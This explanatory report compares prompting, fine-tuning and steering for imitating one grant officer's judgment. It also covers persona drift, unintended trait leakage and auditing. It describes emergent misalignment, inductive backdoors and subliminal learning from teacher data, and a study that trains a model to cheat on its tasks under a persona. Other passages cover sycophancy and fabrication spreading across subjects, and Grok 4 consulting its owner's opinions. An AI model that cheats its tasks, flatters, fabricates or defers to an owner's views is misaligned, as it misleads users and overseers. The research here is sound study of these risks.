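A model can generalize differently from the same material depending on whether it gets that material in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts in each of these ways, then asked about things that follow from them. For instance, given that "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model should work out that glon are less dangerous than femp.

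The biggest difference was on fictional celebrities. The fine-tuned model had learned descriptions that followed each name, and it almost never picked the right name when given only the description. With the same facts in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. Prompting also did much better on conclusions that combine two facts, and somewhat better on the nonsense comparisons. It helped very little with categories the model knew only one fact about.

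The officer's file could easily contain facts of this kind. Suppose one application has a note that the Delaney family runs Harbour Arts, and another has a note that she won't fund the Delaneys again. A model with both notes in its prompt can connect them and reject a new application from Harbour Arts, but a model trained on the notes may never make that connection.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the training material in its prompt and write out what follows from it, then adding these conclusions to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as putting the material in the prompt, and in many cases better. A builder could do the same with the officer's notes, but might train the model on some wrong conclusions.

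These experiments concern facts and logic, and taste may behave differently. In Sui and colleagues' tests, private adapters predicted which tag a person would give a film better than prompts containing past cases did, but the films were all the same kind of case as the training data. Nobody seems to have trained and prompted models on one person's decisions and then compared them in a field that person had never judged.

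### Steering vectors on new material

A vector can also have different effects on different cases of the same kind. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, made vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on two models that are now old. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the intended answer changed as they increased the steering strength. In several sets, the preference fell on almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the intended answer was "yes" or was labelled with a particular letter, even though the researchers had balanced both in the training examples.

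A vector that makes the officer's model more cautious on average could still make it less cautious on many applications. The approval rate would look right, and the problem would show up only when decisions are compared case by case.

Tan and colleagues then changed the instructions in the prompt. Vectors that had worked before mostly kept working, but their effect was weaker on average. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under the old and new instructions. That is a drawback for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behavior the model wouldn't show by itself.

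Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) found similar limits in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They made 36 vectors for features of writing style from answers to general questions, then used them on summaries and emails. Many had much less effect on these new tasks, especially summaries, though the vector for writing like a tweet had more. Adding several vectors at once weakened their effects with all four methods they used to combine them. This counts against imitating an officer by combining separate vectors for caution, thrift and deference to the rulebook.

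When a steering vector fails on new questions, the cause may be the questions themselves rather than poor transfer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect what influenced its answer. On Gemma 3 12B, the effect depended mainly on which questions the researchers steered, and much less on which questions they used to make the vector. If the officer's caution vector does nothing on medical applications, a vector made from medical applications might do nothing there either, and the builder has to test both to find out.

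A vector can also be consistent and distinct inside the model and still have little effect on its answers. In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) made vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law. On both of their models, repeated attempts gave nearly the same vector for each occupation, and even the two legal roles stayed distinct. Adding the vector raised the share of answers that were fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points on Qwen 2.5 7B but only 7.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. On questions outside the occupation's field, the role was still present in the activations, but answers seldom expressed it fully.

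VISTA transferred only in part, since a new survey required a new hypernetwork to make the vectors.

### Long conversations

A description stays in the context throughout a conversation, but its influence can fade. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others the user asked for practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan. The researchers paused each conversation at ten points and asked a fixed set of test questions.

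The models stayed in character less as the conversations went on, and they drifted faster when the requests were practical. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no character. The description was still in the model's context at the end, since no conversation came close to filling it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other evidence that drift can start within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the model gives the instructions less weight as the rest of the conversation grows.

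Models can also drift away from their default behavior. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters. They subtracted the average activations across all the characters from the average for the model's ordinary behavior as an assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how much the model is acting as its usual self. Models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature.

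The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where a reply landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. This kind of drift therefore does not simply build up over time, and a change of subject may bring the model back.

Together, the two studies suggest that the officer's model would probably become more generic over a long working session. Questions about budgets and deadlines are practical tasks, which kept models near their default in Lu and colleagues' conversations and made models lose their characters fastest in Luz de Araujo and colleagues'.

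Lu and colleagues also tested a way to prevent drift, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum *τ* for how far the activations *h* must point along the axis *v*, which has length one:

*h* becomes *h* + max(0, *τ* − *v*·*h*) · *v*

If the minimum is 5, capping adds 2 to activations that reach only 3 and nothing to activations that already reach 6. It cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that use role-play to get around safety training, with no loss on tests of ability. A builder could try the same with a direction for the officer, but the study only held models to their default assistant, and one person's judgment is likely to have a much less clear direction.

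Steering might seem immune to fading, because the system adds the same vector at every token. The evidence so far is against it:

- Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared steering with prompting over 30 turns. On Qwen, the steered role declined at a rate not reliably different from the prompted one. Using both gave a stronger start, which faded to the level of the prompt alone. On Llama, the steered role stayed below the prompted one throughout.
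- *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how often a model's replies were both fluent and about a chosen concept over 20 turns. Prompting fell from 91% to 71%, while an ordinary added vector fell from 36% to 10%, largely because the model began to repeat itself. The paper's own, more elaborate kind of steering had overtaken prompting by the last turn.
- *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that steering kept traits steadier over five to ten turns. But it compared steered models with unsteered ones, and not with prompted ones.

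The steered model still reads everything it has already written, which may explain why a constant push has a shrinking effect.

### Characters under pressure

The best case for fine-tuning on this point comes from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained three small open models to take on each of 11 invented characters, such as a sarcastic, a loving and a remorseful one. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. A larger model used these statements to answer in character, and the researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer those answers. They then trained the small model further on reflections it wrote about its own character and conversations it held with itself.

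One test compared the trained characters with prompted and steered versions by adding an instruction to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then tried to identify the character from the answer. The instruction easily removed prompted characters. Steered characters resisted it much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen, and trained characters were the most robust on average.

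In another test, the untrained model answered a question in its usual voice, and the trained model wrote the next reply when the user asked to hear more. Models with the full training returned to character well, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.95. Models trained without the reflections and self-conversations scored 0.66 to 0.84.

The trained models' answers were also usually more coherent, according to a language model that compared them in pairs:

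| Trained model judged more coherent than | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Steered model | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

The main limitation for the officer is that character training mostly changes how a model says things. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions all declined, each in its own style. Under pressure, a model could still sound like the officer but stop applying her standards. The characters are also simple and exaggerated, and all three models have 8 billion weights or fewer.

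*Point of Order* (2025) studied real people instead, fine-tuning models on the meeting records of public officials. A classifier tried to identify the speakers in a long simulated meeting. Its score changed between the early and late parts of the meeting by an average of 0.128 with prompts alone and 0.080 with fine-tuning. The score was steadier with fine-tuning in 12 of 18 comparisons. This too is evidence about recognizable speech, and the officials' simulated decisions could have drifted without affecting the score.

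A builder who only wants verdicts can avoid most of these problems by starting a new conversation for every application. That doesn't help a colleague who wants to argue with the model, but the builder can then ask for the verdict again in a new conversation that includes the colleague's new facts and leaves out the argument.

### A new model or a changed mind

The same prompt may produce different decisions when the supplier replaces the model. Zhang and Ma ran the *Twin-2K-500* profiles through several models. Two versions of DeepSeek V3 had almost the same overall accuracy, 72.0% and 71.9%, but differed on a question about a risky vaccine. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, while the older version's simulated twins refused it 1.3% of the time and the newer version's 9.4%. Both versions reproduced 7 of 16 known effects from psychology experiments, while the later V4-Flash reproduced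 11.

A steady score after an update is weak evidence that the model's verdicts have stayed the same. If the old and new versions each agree with the officer on 64% of cases, they could still give opposite verdicts on as many as 72% of cases. The builder should rerun the old applications and check which verdicts have changed.

A change in the person is harder to deal with. Zhang and Ma tested whether models can account for the passage of time, using a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before asking the questions, they told the twins the date or what was happening then. The models usually recognized the dates and events, but their accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.765 and 0.770 for DeepSeek V4-Flash. If people's own answers changed little between rounds, there was little room for improvement. Still, the officer's builder shouldn't count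 on updating her model by telling it that a year has passed.

Once the builder knows what has changed, a description is the easiest profile to correct, because the officer can rewrite the outdated line. With few-shot examples, the builder must also remove the old verdicts that no longer fit. Ellis and Huang found that models often followed a person's past choices when these conflicted with the person's instructions. An adapter needs retraining, perhaps on only a handful of new verdicts. A vector's strength is easy to adjust, but this helps only if the officer's views have shifted along the vector's direction. InterviewSim tested models on interviews later than those in their training data, but mostly on life stories and careers, where a change of mind rarely matters.

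The builder may not notice the change. If the officer judges 40 recent applications and the model's agreement with her drops from 64% to 55%, the drop is only slightly more than one standard error. Asking her is quicker, although many of Ellis and Huang's participants were not good at describing how they decide.

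## Which unintended traits come along

Suppose the grant officer is described to the model as cautious with money. The model becomes more cautious, but it also writes curter letters to applicants and starts marking down projects run by trade unions. The curtness and the lower marks are trait leakage, because neither is in her decision profile.

To measure leakage, a tester picks a trait that the profile doesn't mention and scores the model's answers for it twice:

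leakage = average score with the profile − average score without it

If readers rate curtness from 1 to 7 and the average rises from 2 to 4, the leakage is 2. The model has become less faithful to the officer if readers would rate her own letters a 2, but if they would rate them a 4, it now matches her on a trait it was given no information about. Most of the studies below had no real person to compare the model with, so they show only how far it moved.

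Some leakage is harmless in practice. Curtness doesn't matter if the foundation uses only the verdicts, but a political leaning could change them.

Each method introduces unintended traits in a different way. When a prompt describes a person, the model may fill in the rest of a stereotype. Fine-tuning on narrow data can change the model's behavior on unrelated subjects. A steering vector also brings in traits correlated with the intended one. Few-shot examples seem to introduce unintended traits less than fine-tuning on the same cases does, with one exception.

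### A political label in the prompt

In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people decided whom a driverless car should save when it couldn't save everyone. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They used a short instruction to give the model a persona, such as a conservative, a progressive, a man or someone with a PhD.

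For each persona the researchers calculated nine preferences, such as how strongly the model favors the young over the old, on a scale from −1 to 1. They then measured how far apart two opposite personas were:

distance = √((*p*₁ − *q*₁)² + … + (*p*₉ − *q*₉)²)

For GPT-4o, the conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, the largest distance for any pair and equivalent to a shift of 0.16 in each of the nine preferences. Among the human participants, politics made little difference, and age and gender made the most. The progressive persona reversed GPT-4o's preference for saving people of high social status, while no human group reversed any of the nine preferences.

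The political labels also made GPT-4o less like the people they named. With no persona, its preferences were 0.85 away from those of the participants as a whole. As a conservative it was 0.90 away from real conservatives, and as a progressive it was 1.16 away from real progressives. Other labels brought it closer to the people they named. As an older person, for instance, it was 0.71 away from real older people.

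These are old models, and a one-line label leaves the model far more to fill in than a full description of the officer would. But a description can suggest politics without mentioning it, and "cautious with money" might be enough. A long profile doesn't rule out the problem either, since Peng and colleagues' digital twins stayed close to a demographic stereotype even with hundreds of answers from the person they were meant to imitate. The officer can check by asking the model some political questions with and without the line about money.

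### Training on narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaved badly on tasks unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that other teams have since produced it with bad medical advice and in several families of models.

The officer's file contains nothing so plainly harmful. Graham and colleagues' own experiment is closer to her case, because they trained GPT-4.1 on respectable professional writing. One dataset paired 200 economics questions, as many as her recorded decisions, with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. Another paired the same questions with left-leaning answers. Both datasets covered only economics.

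The trained models shifted in the matching direction on criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste, and even shifted somewhat on food and holidays. Their scores on a standard math test stayed within one point of the original model's. On eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, up from 0% before training.

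The training data didn't need to be political on purpose:

- 62 questions on practical finance, such as pricing and revenue forecasts, produced about three quarters of the shift that the economics questions did.
- 50 questions on workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, produced about 90% of the shift of the left-leaning economics answers.
- Even deliberately balanced economics answers moved the model to the right of where it had started.

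Ideology explains only part of the shift. On questions that probe for hard-left views, the model trained on *right*-leaning economics also became more extreme, with its score rising from 0.11 to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of those questions encourage extreme answers, so training may have made the model less restrained in general as well as changing its politics. Some of the shift looks like word association, since the right-trained models preferred to turn right at a fork in the road. The effect was smaller on Gemma 3 12B, an open model.

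To compare few-shot examples with training, Graham and colleagues put five of the training answers in the original model's system prompt. On new economics questions, where the shift was intended, this produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects it generally produced much less, and for the right-leaning answers it produced little. This counts in favor of few-shot examples, but a builder might use more than five, and the shift on other subjects could grow with the number.

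They also tried describing an economist who emphasizes market efficiency. This changed the model's tone a great deal but its underlying views less consistently, so a description may affect how the officer's model writes more than what it decides.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The leading explanation is that training strengthens a character the model can already represent. OpenAI examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations into many separate features, often ones people can interpret. One feature corresponded to a misaligned persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) calls it the "toxic persona" feature and reports that it grew stronger as the share of incorrect answers in the training data rose.

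*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Training on harmful data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Steering a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering also brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. This is good evidence that the features cause the behavior. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origins of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

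Training can bring out a whole character even when the data calls for only one habit. To learn a narrow habit, a model must learn both a behavior and when to apply it, and a character doesn't require that second part. Graham and colleagues cite work by Soligo and others which found that the broad change is easier for a model to learn.

Milder characters spread too. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to be sycophantic or to make things up in one field did the same when giving advice on health, careers and car maintenance. Both traits showed up more strongly than an "evil" character did. A model trained on the officer's rejections could likewise take on the character of a strict reviewer and object to things she doesn't care about.

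Larger models may be at greater risk. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in models with more than 200 billion weights, but not in those with fewer than 70 billion. It tested only 12 models on medical data, but found a strong correlation (0.90) between size and damage there. Many of the studies of fidelity to one person used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, so a builder who moves to a larger model for better judgment can't assume that leakage will be as mild as in those studies.

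### Harmless facts that add up to a person

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), also by Betley and colleagues, is the most relevant to training on one person's record. The researchers fine-tuned models on short questions and answers about details of a person's life, such as birthplace and favorite music. No single answer was harmful or identified the person, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The models took on his identity, and their answers to unrelated questions about ethics and everyday life changed.

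Berczi, Kim and colleagues followed this up by training GPT-4.1 on 90 such facts. The model answered biographical questions as Hitler 71% of the time after two passes through the facts and 99% of the time after five.

They also found that the facts had this effect when placed in the prompt, without any training. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time. With about ten, its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the drop was smaller, from 91 to 74.

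Berczi and colleagues explain both results by treating the model as if it were weighing evidence about who is speaking:

log odds of a character = starting value + shift from training + shift from the prompt

Suppose the odds of the character start at 1 to 64 and each fact doubles them. After three facts the odds are 1 to 8, or 11%. After six they are even, and after ten they are 16 to 1, or 94%. So a few more facts can turn a slight tendency into a nearly complete change of character.

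Like that training data, the officer's record is a large set of harmless details that together fit only one person. Up to a point, the builder wants the model to infer her whole character from them, because that would help it judge medical research, which she has never reviewed. But the model may fill in the rest from a character it already knows. For a Supreme Court justice, that would be the public image, including any caricature.

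The model has no stored character for an unknown officer, which should offer some protection against unintended traits. Prompts with up to 90 facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds produced essentially no change of character, and Berczi and colleagues suggest that the effect requires a figure who is well represented in the model's original training data. That may also explain why Graham and colleagues' economics examples had little effect beyond economics when given in a prompt. But in the original study, training models on bird names did change their character. Training on the officer's record could also push the model towards a familiar type, such as the thrifty conservative, even if she isn't one.

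### When another model writes the training data

Builders often use a second model to expand a thin record. For the officer, it might write out reasons for her old verdicts or draft the pairs of assessments that DPO needs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that the second model's own traits can pass to a model trained on such data even when the text never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

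Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

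Reading the training data would not reveal the problem, since it consists only of numbers.

Nief and colleagues found that in open models the effect was weak when the LoRA adapter's rank was very low or very high, and disappeared when they trained all the model's weights. The rank at which a trait spread most varied with the trait. It was 8 for a preference for cats and 64 for a preference for eagles.

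The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, Qwen 2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training at rank 32 raised this to 50.4% when the model had the same system prompt as in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt.

Even if the effect is an artifact of LoRA, it still matters to a builder who plans to use LoRA. The officer's model would also normally have the same system prompt in training and in use, which is when the effect is strongest. It is more reassuring that the experiments used 10,000 sequences per dataset, far more than the drafts a builder would make from 200 applications, and that Llama 3.1 showed no effect. Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company can tell whether LoRA explains the effect in those models too.

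Another team found that the effect disappears when the tokens that teacher and student would predict differently are left out of training. When the training data are real assessments instead of numbers, though, the student may also have the most to learn from those tokens. A simpler precaution is to have the officer write or dictate the reasons herself.

### What travels with a steering vector

As in the earlier toy example, a caution vector also includes incidental differences between the cautious and bold texts, such as how formal they are.

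Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested for unintended effects on safety, truthfulness, fairness, privacy and ethics. Their main examples come from steering Llama 3.1 8B towards joy or anger, but they also report side effects of prompting and fine-tuning.

| Target | Method | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | Vector | Less awareness of privacy, more bias |
| Joy | Vector and prompt | Weaker resistance to attempts to get around safety training |
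| Anger | Vector | More toxic language, but fewer leaks of private information |
| Joy and anger | Vector and prompt | Worse judgments on explicit questions of ethics |
| Agreeableness | Vector | More agreement with stereotypes |
| Neuroticism | Supervised fine-tuning | Weaker resistance to attempts to get around safety training |
| Openness | Prompt | More awareness of privacy |

Human psychology suggests some of these effects, such as anger bringing toxic language, but not others, such as how much joy reduced safety. The researchers tested many combinations of trait, method and task and picked out the most notable results, so a few may be due to chance. The table doesn't show every method for every trait, so it can't be used to rank the methods, but it does show that leakage isn't limited to vectors.

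Blas and colleagues measured how steering one personality trait changed the other four. They raised the steering strength in steps, calculated the correlation between the target trait and each of the others, and averaged the absolute values. The average was 0.4 on Qwen3 8B and 0.7 on Gemma 3 12B, where 0 would mean that the other traits didn't move with the target.

They describe this correlation as the amount the other traits move per unit of steering, but a correlation measures how regularly two traits move together, not how far. If one trait rises from 1 to 5 while another rises only from 3.0 to 3.1, the correlation can still be close to 1. The calculation also leaves out changes that don't roughly follow a straight line, so it would miss a side effect that appears suddenly at high steering strength.

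Human traits are correlated too. Conscientious people tend to be more agreeable and less neurotic, and extraverts tend to be more open. The steered models matched this pattern in only 46% of cases, and none matched it completely. Agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together in 10 of 13 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness moved in opposite directions in only one.

Reproducing how traits occur together in people would not be enough to model the officer. Careful people may tend to be agreeable, but she might be careful and blunt. The builder needs to raise the model's caution while keeping its agreeableness at her level.

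If the builder has a second vector *u* of length one for the unwanted trait, subtracting it seems an obvious solution:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u*)*u*

Removing the part of the earlier toy caution vector (3, 1) that lies along an unwanted direction (0, 1) leaves (3, 0). But the vectors for different personality traits already overlap very little. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured an average overlap of about 0.09 on Llama 3.1 8B, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The traits that Blas and colleagues studied still moved together, probably because later layers recombine them. Subtraction can't remove a connection that arises after the layer where the builder adds the vector.

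### Screening the record before training

A builder can use persona vectors to look for leakage in advance. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. The builder starts with a written description of a trait, has a model produce answers with and without the trait, and subtracts the average activations for the second set from the average for the first. The result is an ordinary steering vector, which the builder can also use to measure the trait. For activations *h* and a vector *v* of length one, the measurement is *v*·*h*.

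To screen the officer's record, a builder would take a reading on each of her notes and on a note the original model writes about the same application. If her notes average 5 for curtness and the model's average 2, training on hers will probably make the model curter. The builder could then remove the curtest notes, or steer against the trait after training by giving the vector a negative multiplier.

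*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* comes closest to measuring how sensitive such a gauge is. Its "toxic persona" feature became stronger with as little as 5% incorrect data in the training mixture, and the paper suggests using the feature to flag suspicious data. This result indicates how small a problem the gauge might detect, but not how much leakage a builder would prevent by removing the flagged cases.

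A gauge also doesn't separate unintended traits from real resemblance to the person. If the officer's curtest notes are her rejections of weak budgets, removing them also removes the decisions that best show her standards. Rewriting them may be better. When Graham and colleagues put the same economics answers into a chatbot's usual tone, the shift on other subjects weakened. Rewritten notes would still contain her verdicts and reasons, although the model rewriting them could add traits of its own.

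A builder can also screen a record by putting a few examples from it in a model's prompt. Graham and colleagues found that this often revealed the direction of the later leakage, although training sometimes produced large shifts where the examples had produced none. Another option is to train a small model on the record first. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) built datasets with unexpected effects on a model with 1.7 billion weights, then trained five other models on each. For 72% of the datasets, the effect appeared in all five. The effects of the most surprising datasets carried over less often, at 53%. Emergent misalignment seems to grow with model size, so finding no problem in a small model is weaker evidence than finding one.

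### Reducing leakage during and after training

Mixing ordinary chatbot data into the training set is a common precaution. Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of it to their economics data. The right-leaning model then shifted significantly in only two of ten areas, but the left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly in all ten.

Making the training gentler doesn't help in the way a builder would hope. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that the rate at which a trait appears outside the training subject often follows from the rate inside it:

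probit(rate outside) = *a* + *b* · probit(rate inside)

The probit function turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, a model that shows the trait in 84% of answers on its training subject shows it in 50% elsewhere. If less training lowers the first rate to 50%, the second falls to 16%. Models trained with smaller adapters or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) showed the trait less often elsewhere, but mostly because they had learned it less well, which moved them back along this line.

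The depth of the trained layers affected how far unsafe behavior spread for a given amount of learning, but the paper does not settle why. A builder who trained only some layers would still have to check whether those layers can learn the officer's judgment.

Another approach is to confine the trained character to certain situations. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a behavior spread further when the persona in the training prompt was close to the model's default one. The researchers first trained the model to respond under a "Competitor" persona as it would by default, then trained it to cheat on its tasks under that persona. A measure of how well the cheating stayed confined to the persona fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Putting a distinctive label on every training case, such as "decide as Officer 7 would", might therefore protect other uses of the same model. It wouldn't help with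 the officer's own cases, because they all carry the label.

Counter-evidence in the prompt works only after light training. Berczi and colleagues prompted their Hitler-trained models with normal chatbot answers, such as one explaining that an AI doesn't wear glasses. This undid 68% of the damage to unrelated answers in models trained for two passes, but only 14% in models trained for five. If the builder uses a description or a steering vector instead of training, they can delete the troublesome line or set the vector's strength to zero, and the leakage should stop in the next conversation.

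### Has anyone compared all four methods?

No published study appears to have compared leakage across all four methods for the same person. Banayeeanzade and colleagues used all four and measured side effects, but for emotions and personality traits. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models the same historical figures through a system prompt, biographical facts in the context, supervised fine-tuning and character training. It left out steering and tested whether the models internally represent the figures' outdated beliefs as true, rather than measuring leakage.

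Persona Non Grata comes closest to measuring leakage itself. Li and colleagues gave four models the same 25 invented personalities through a system prompt, few-shot examples added to that prompt, and steering, then counted unsafe answers to harmful requests. Steering produced the most unsafe answers on Llama 3.1 8B, while system prompts produced the most on Gemma and Qwen. The riskiest personalities were much the same on every model when prompted, but steering could reverse the risk ranking. On Llama, a conscientious and agreeable personality was among the safest when prompted and the least safe when steered, and matching the strength of the two methods didn't remove the difference.

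This is probably because that model's direction for conscientiousness points partly away from its direction for refusing harmful requests. Steering the model to judge like a conscientious officer could therefore make it less likely to refuse such requests, and testing a model that was only prompted to judge like her would not reveal the problem.

A fair comparison for one person would start with four models that agree with the officer equally often on unseen applications. Otherwise, the method that had learned least about her would seem to add the fewest unintended traits. The researchers would then ask the models and the officer about subjects her profile doesn't cover, such as politics, manners and honesty. Her answers would show which changes in the models were correct guesses and which were leakage that moved their answers away from hers. The original model's answers would show which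 differences from her were already present.

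## What an auditor can inspect and verify

Suppose a theatre complains that the grant officer's model rejected its application unfairly, and the foundation's board hires an outside auditor. The auditor has to find out what the builder told or taught the model, which evidence led to the rejection, whether the model behaves as specified, and whether the foundation could withdraw the officer's profile if she asked. A method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

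| Method | What did the builder tell or teach the model? | Which evidence drove this decision? | Does the model behave as specified? | Can the foundation withdraw the profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | Readable, if the logged prompt is the one in use | Delete a line and rerun | Test each line against new verdicts | Yes, by deleting the text |
| Past decisions in the prompt | Cases readable, but not the pattern the model picked up | Remove a case and rerun | Test against held-back verdicts | Yes, by deleting the cases and any summaries of them |
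| Fine-tuning | Training file, if the builder kept it; otherwise faint traces | Very hard to tell, since removing one case means retraining | Test against held-back verdicts and the original model | Yes for a private adapter; shared weights need retraining |
| Steering | Exact numbers, but not their meaning | Set the strength to zero and rerun, which tests only the whole vector | Test at several strengths | Yes for the vector, but not for a shared network that made it |

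To repeat a decision, an auditor needs a record of the full prompt, the model version, any adapter or steering vector, and the randomness setting.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

Even a fully readable prompt can leave out something that shapes the model's judgment. Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025. Grok shows users a log of its reasoning and searches, and within two days some users noticed that it was looking up Musk's opinions.

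The software developer Simon Willison reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and requested a one-word answer (Willison, 2025, *Grok*). The log showed a search of Musk's posts on X and a note that his views might guide the answer, and Grok answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

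The behavior was inconsistent. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides.

Grok repeats its system prompt on request, and the prompt didn't mention Musk. The prompt included an instruction to find sources representing all parties for controversial questions. Willison's best guess was that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI.

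xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinion and looked for what xAI or Musk had said. Willison (2025) recorded the main change to the prompt, a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, according to The Decoder, xAI had written in a comment in the prompt that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

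An auditor who had read only the original prompt would have found nothing wrong. The prompt told the model who built it, and the habit of searching for Musk's views apparently came from training. The software architect Tim Kellogg said in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* that the behavior "seems baked into the core of Grok". The new line tells the model not to act on its association with Musk, but can't remove that association from the weights.

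The search log is better evidence than a stated reason because it records something the model did, but it doesn't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer. To test that, xAI could have asked the question many times with the search allowed and many times with it blocked, then compared the answers.

A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. xAI partly blamed an earlier series of antisemitic posts on a line in Grok's prompt about not being afraid to offend people. Willison points out that this line does not appear in xAI's published prompt history (*Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, 2025). The officer's auditor should therefore ask for the text that the system sent to the model with the theatre's application.

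Outsiders can also test a model without relying on its prompt. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the newspaper asked different versions of Grok political questions. By July 11, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, but answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. The auditor could similarly rerun a fixed set of applications after every change to the officer's prompt.

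### Traces of training in a model's activations

For a fine-tuned model, the training file is the best record of what the builder taught it. If the file is missing, the auditor may be able to recover some of its content from the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this in three steps:

1. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one.
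2. At a middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens, then averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They translated the average differences into words. They also added them to the fine-tuned model as steering vectors, to see what it would write.

In a model trained on risky financial advice, the differences translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments", even though the web texts were chosen without regard to finance.

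The researchers gave these results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With five chances to question each model, the agent identified at least the general subject for 91% of them and gave a largely correct account of the details for 30%. An agent that could only question the models managed 39% and 1%, even with 50 chances.

The auditor already knows that the officer's model learned from grant applications. Whether it also learned to mark down trade unions is a detail, and even the better agent usually failed to identify details. Mixing one part unrelated text into ten parts training data also weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts the agents on average identified no more than the general subject. Builders mix in ordinary data to reduce trait leakage, so a careful builder could unintentionally make the auditor's job harder.

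Tools made for the original model may not help an auditor inspect the adapted one. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder trained only on the original model's activations can miss what an adapter adds. It recommends training a new one on the difference between the original and adapted models.

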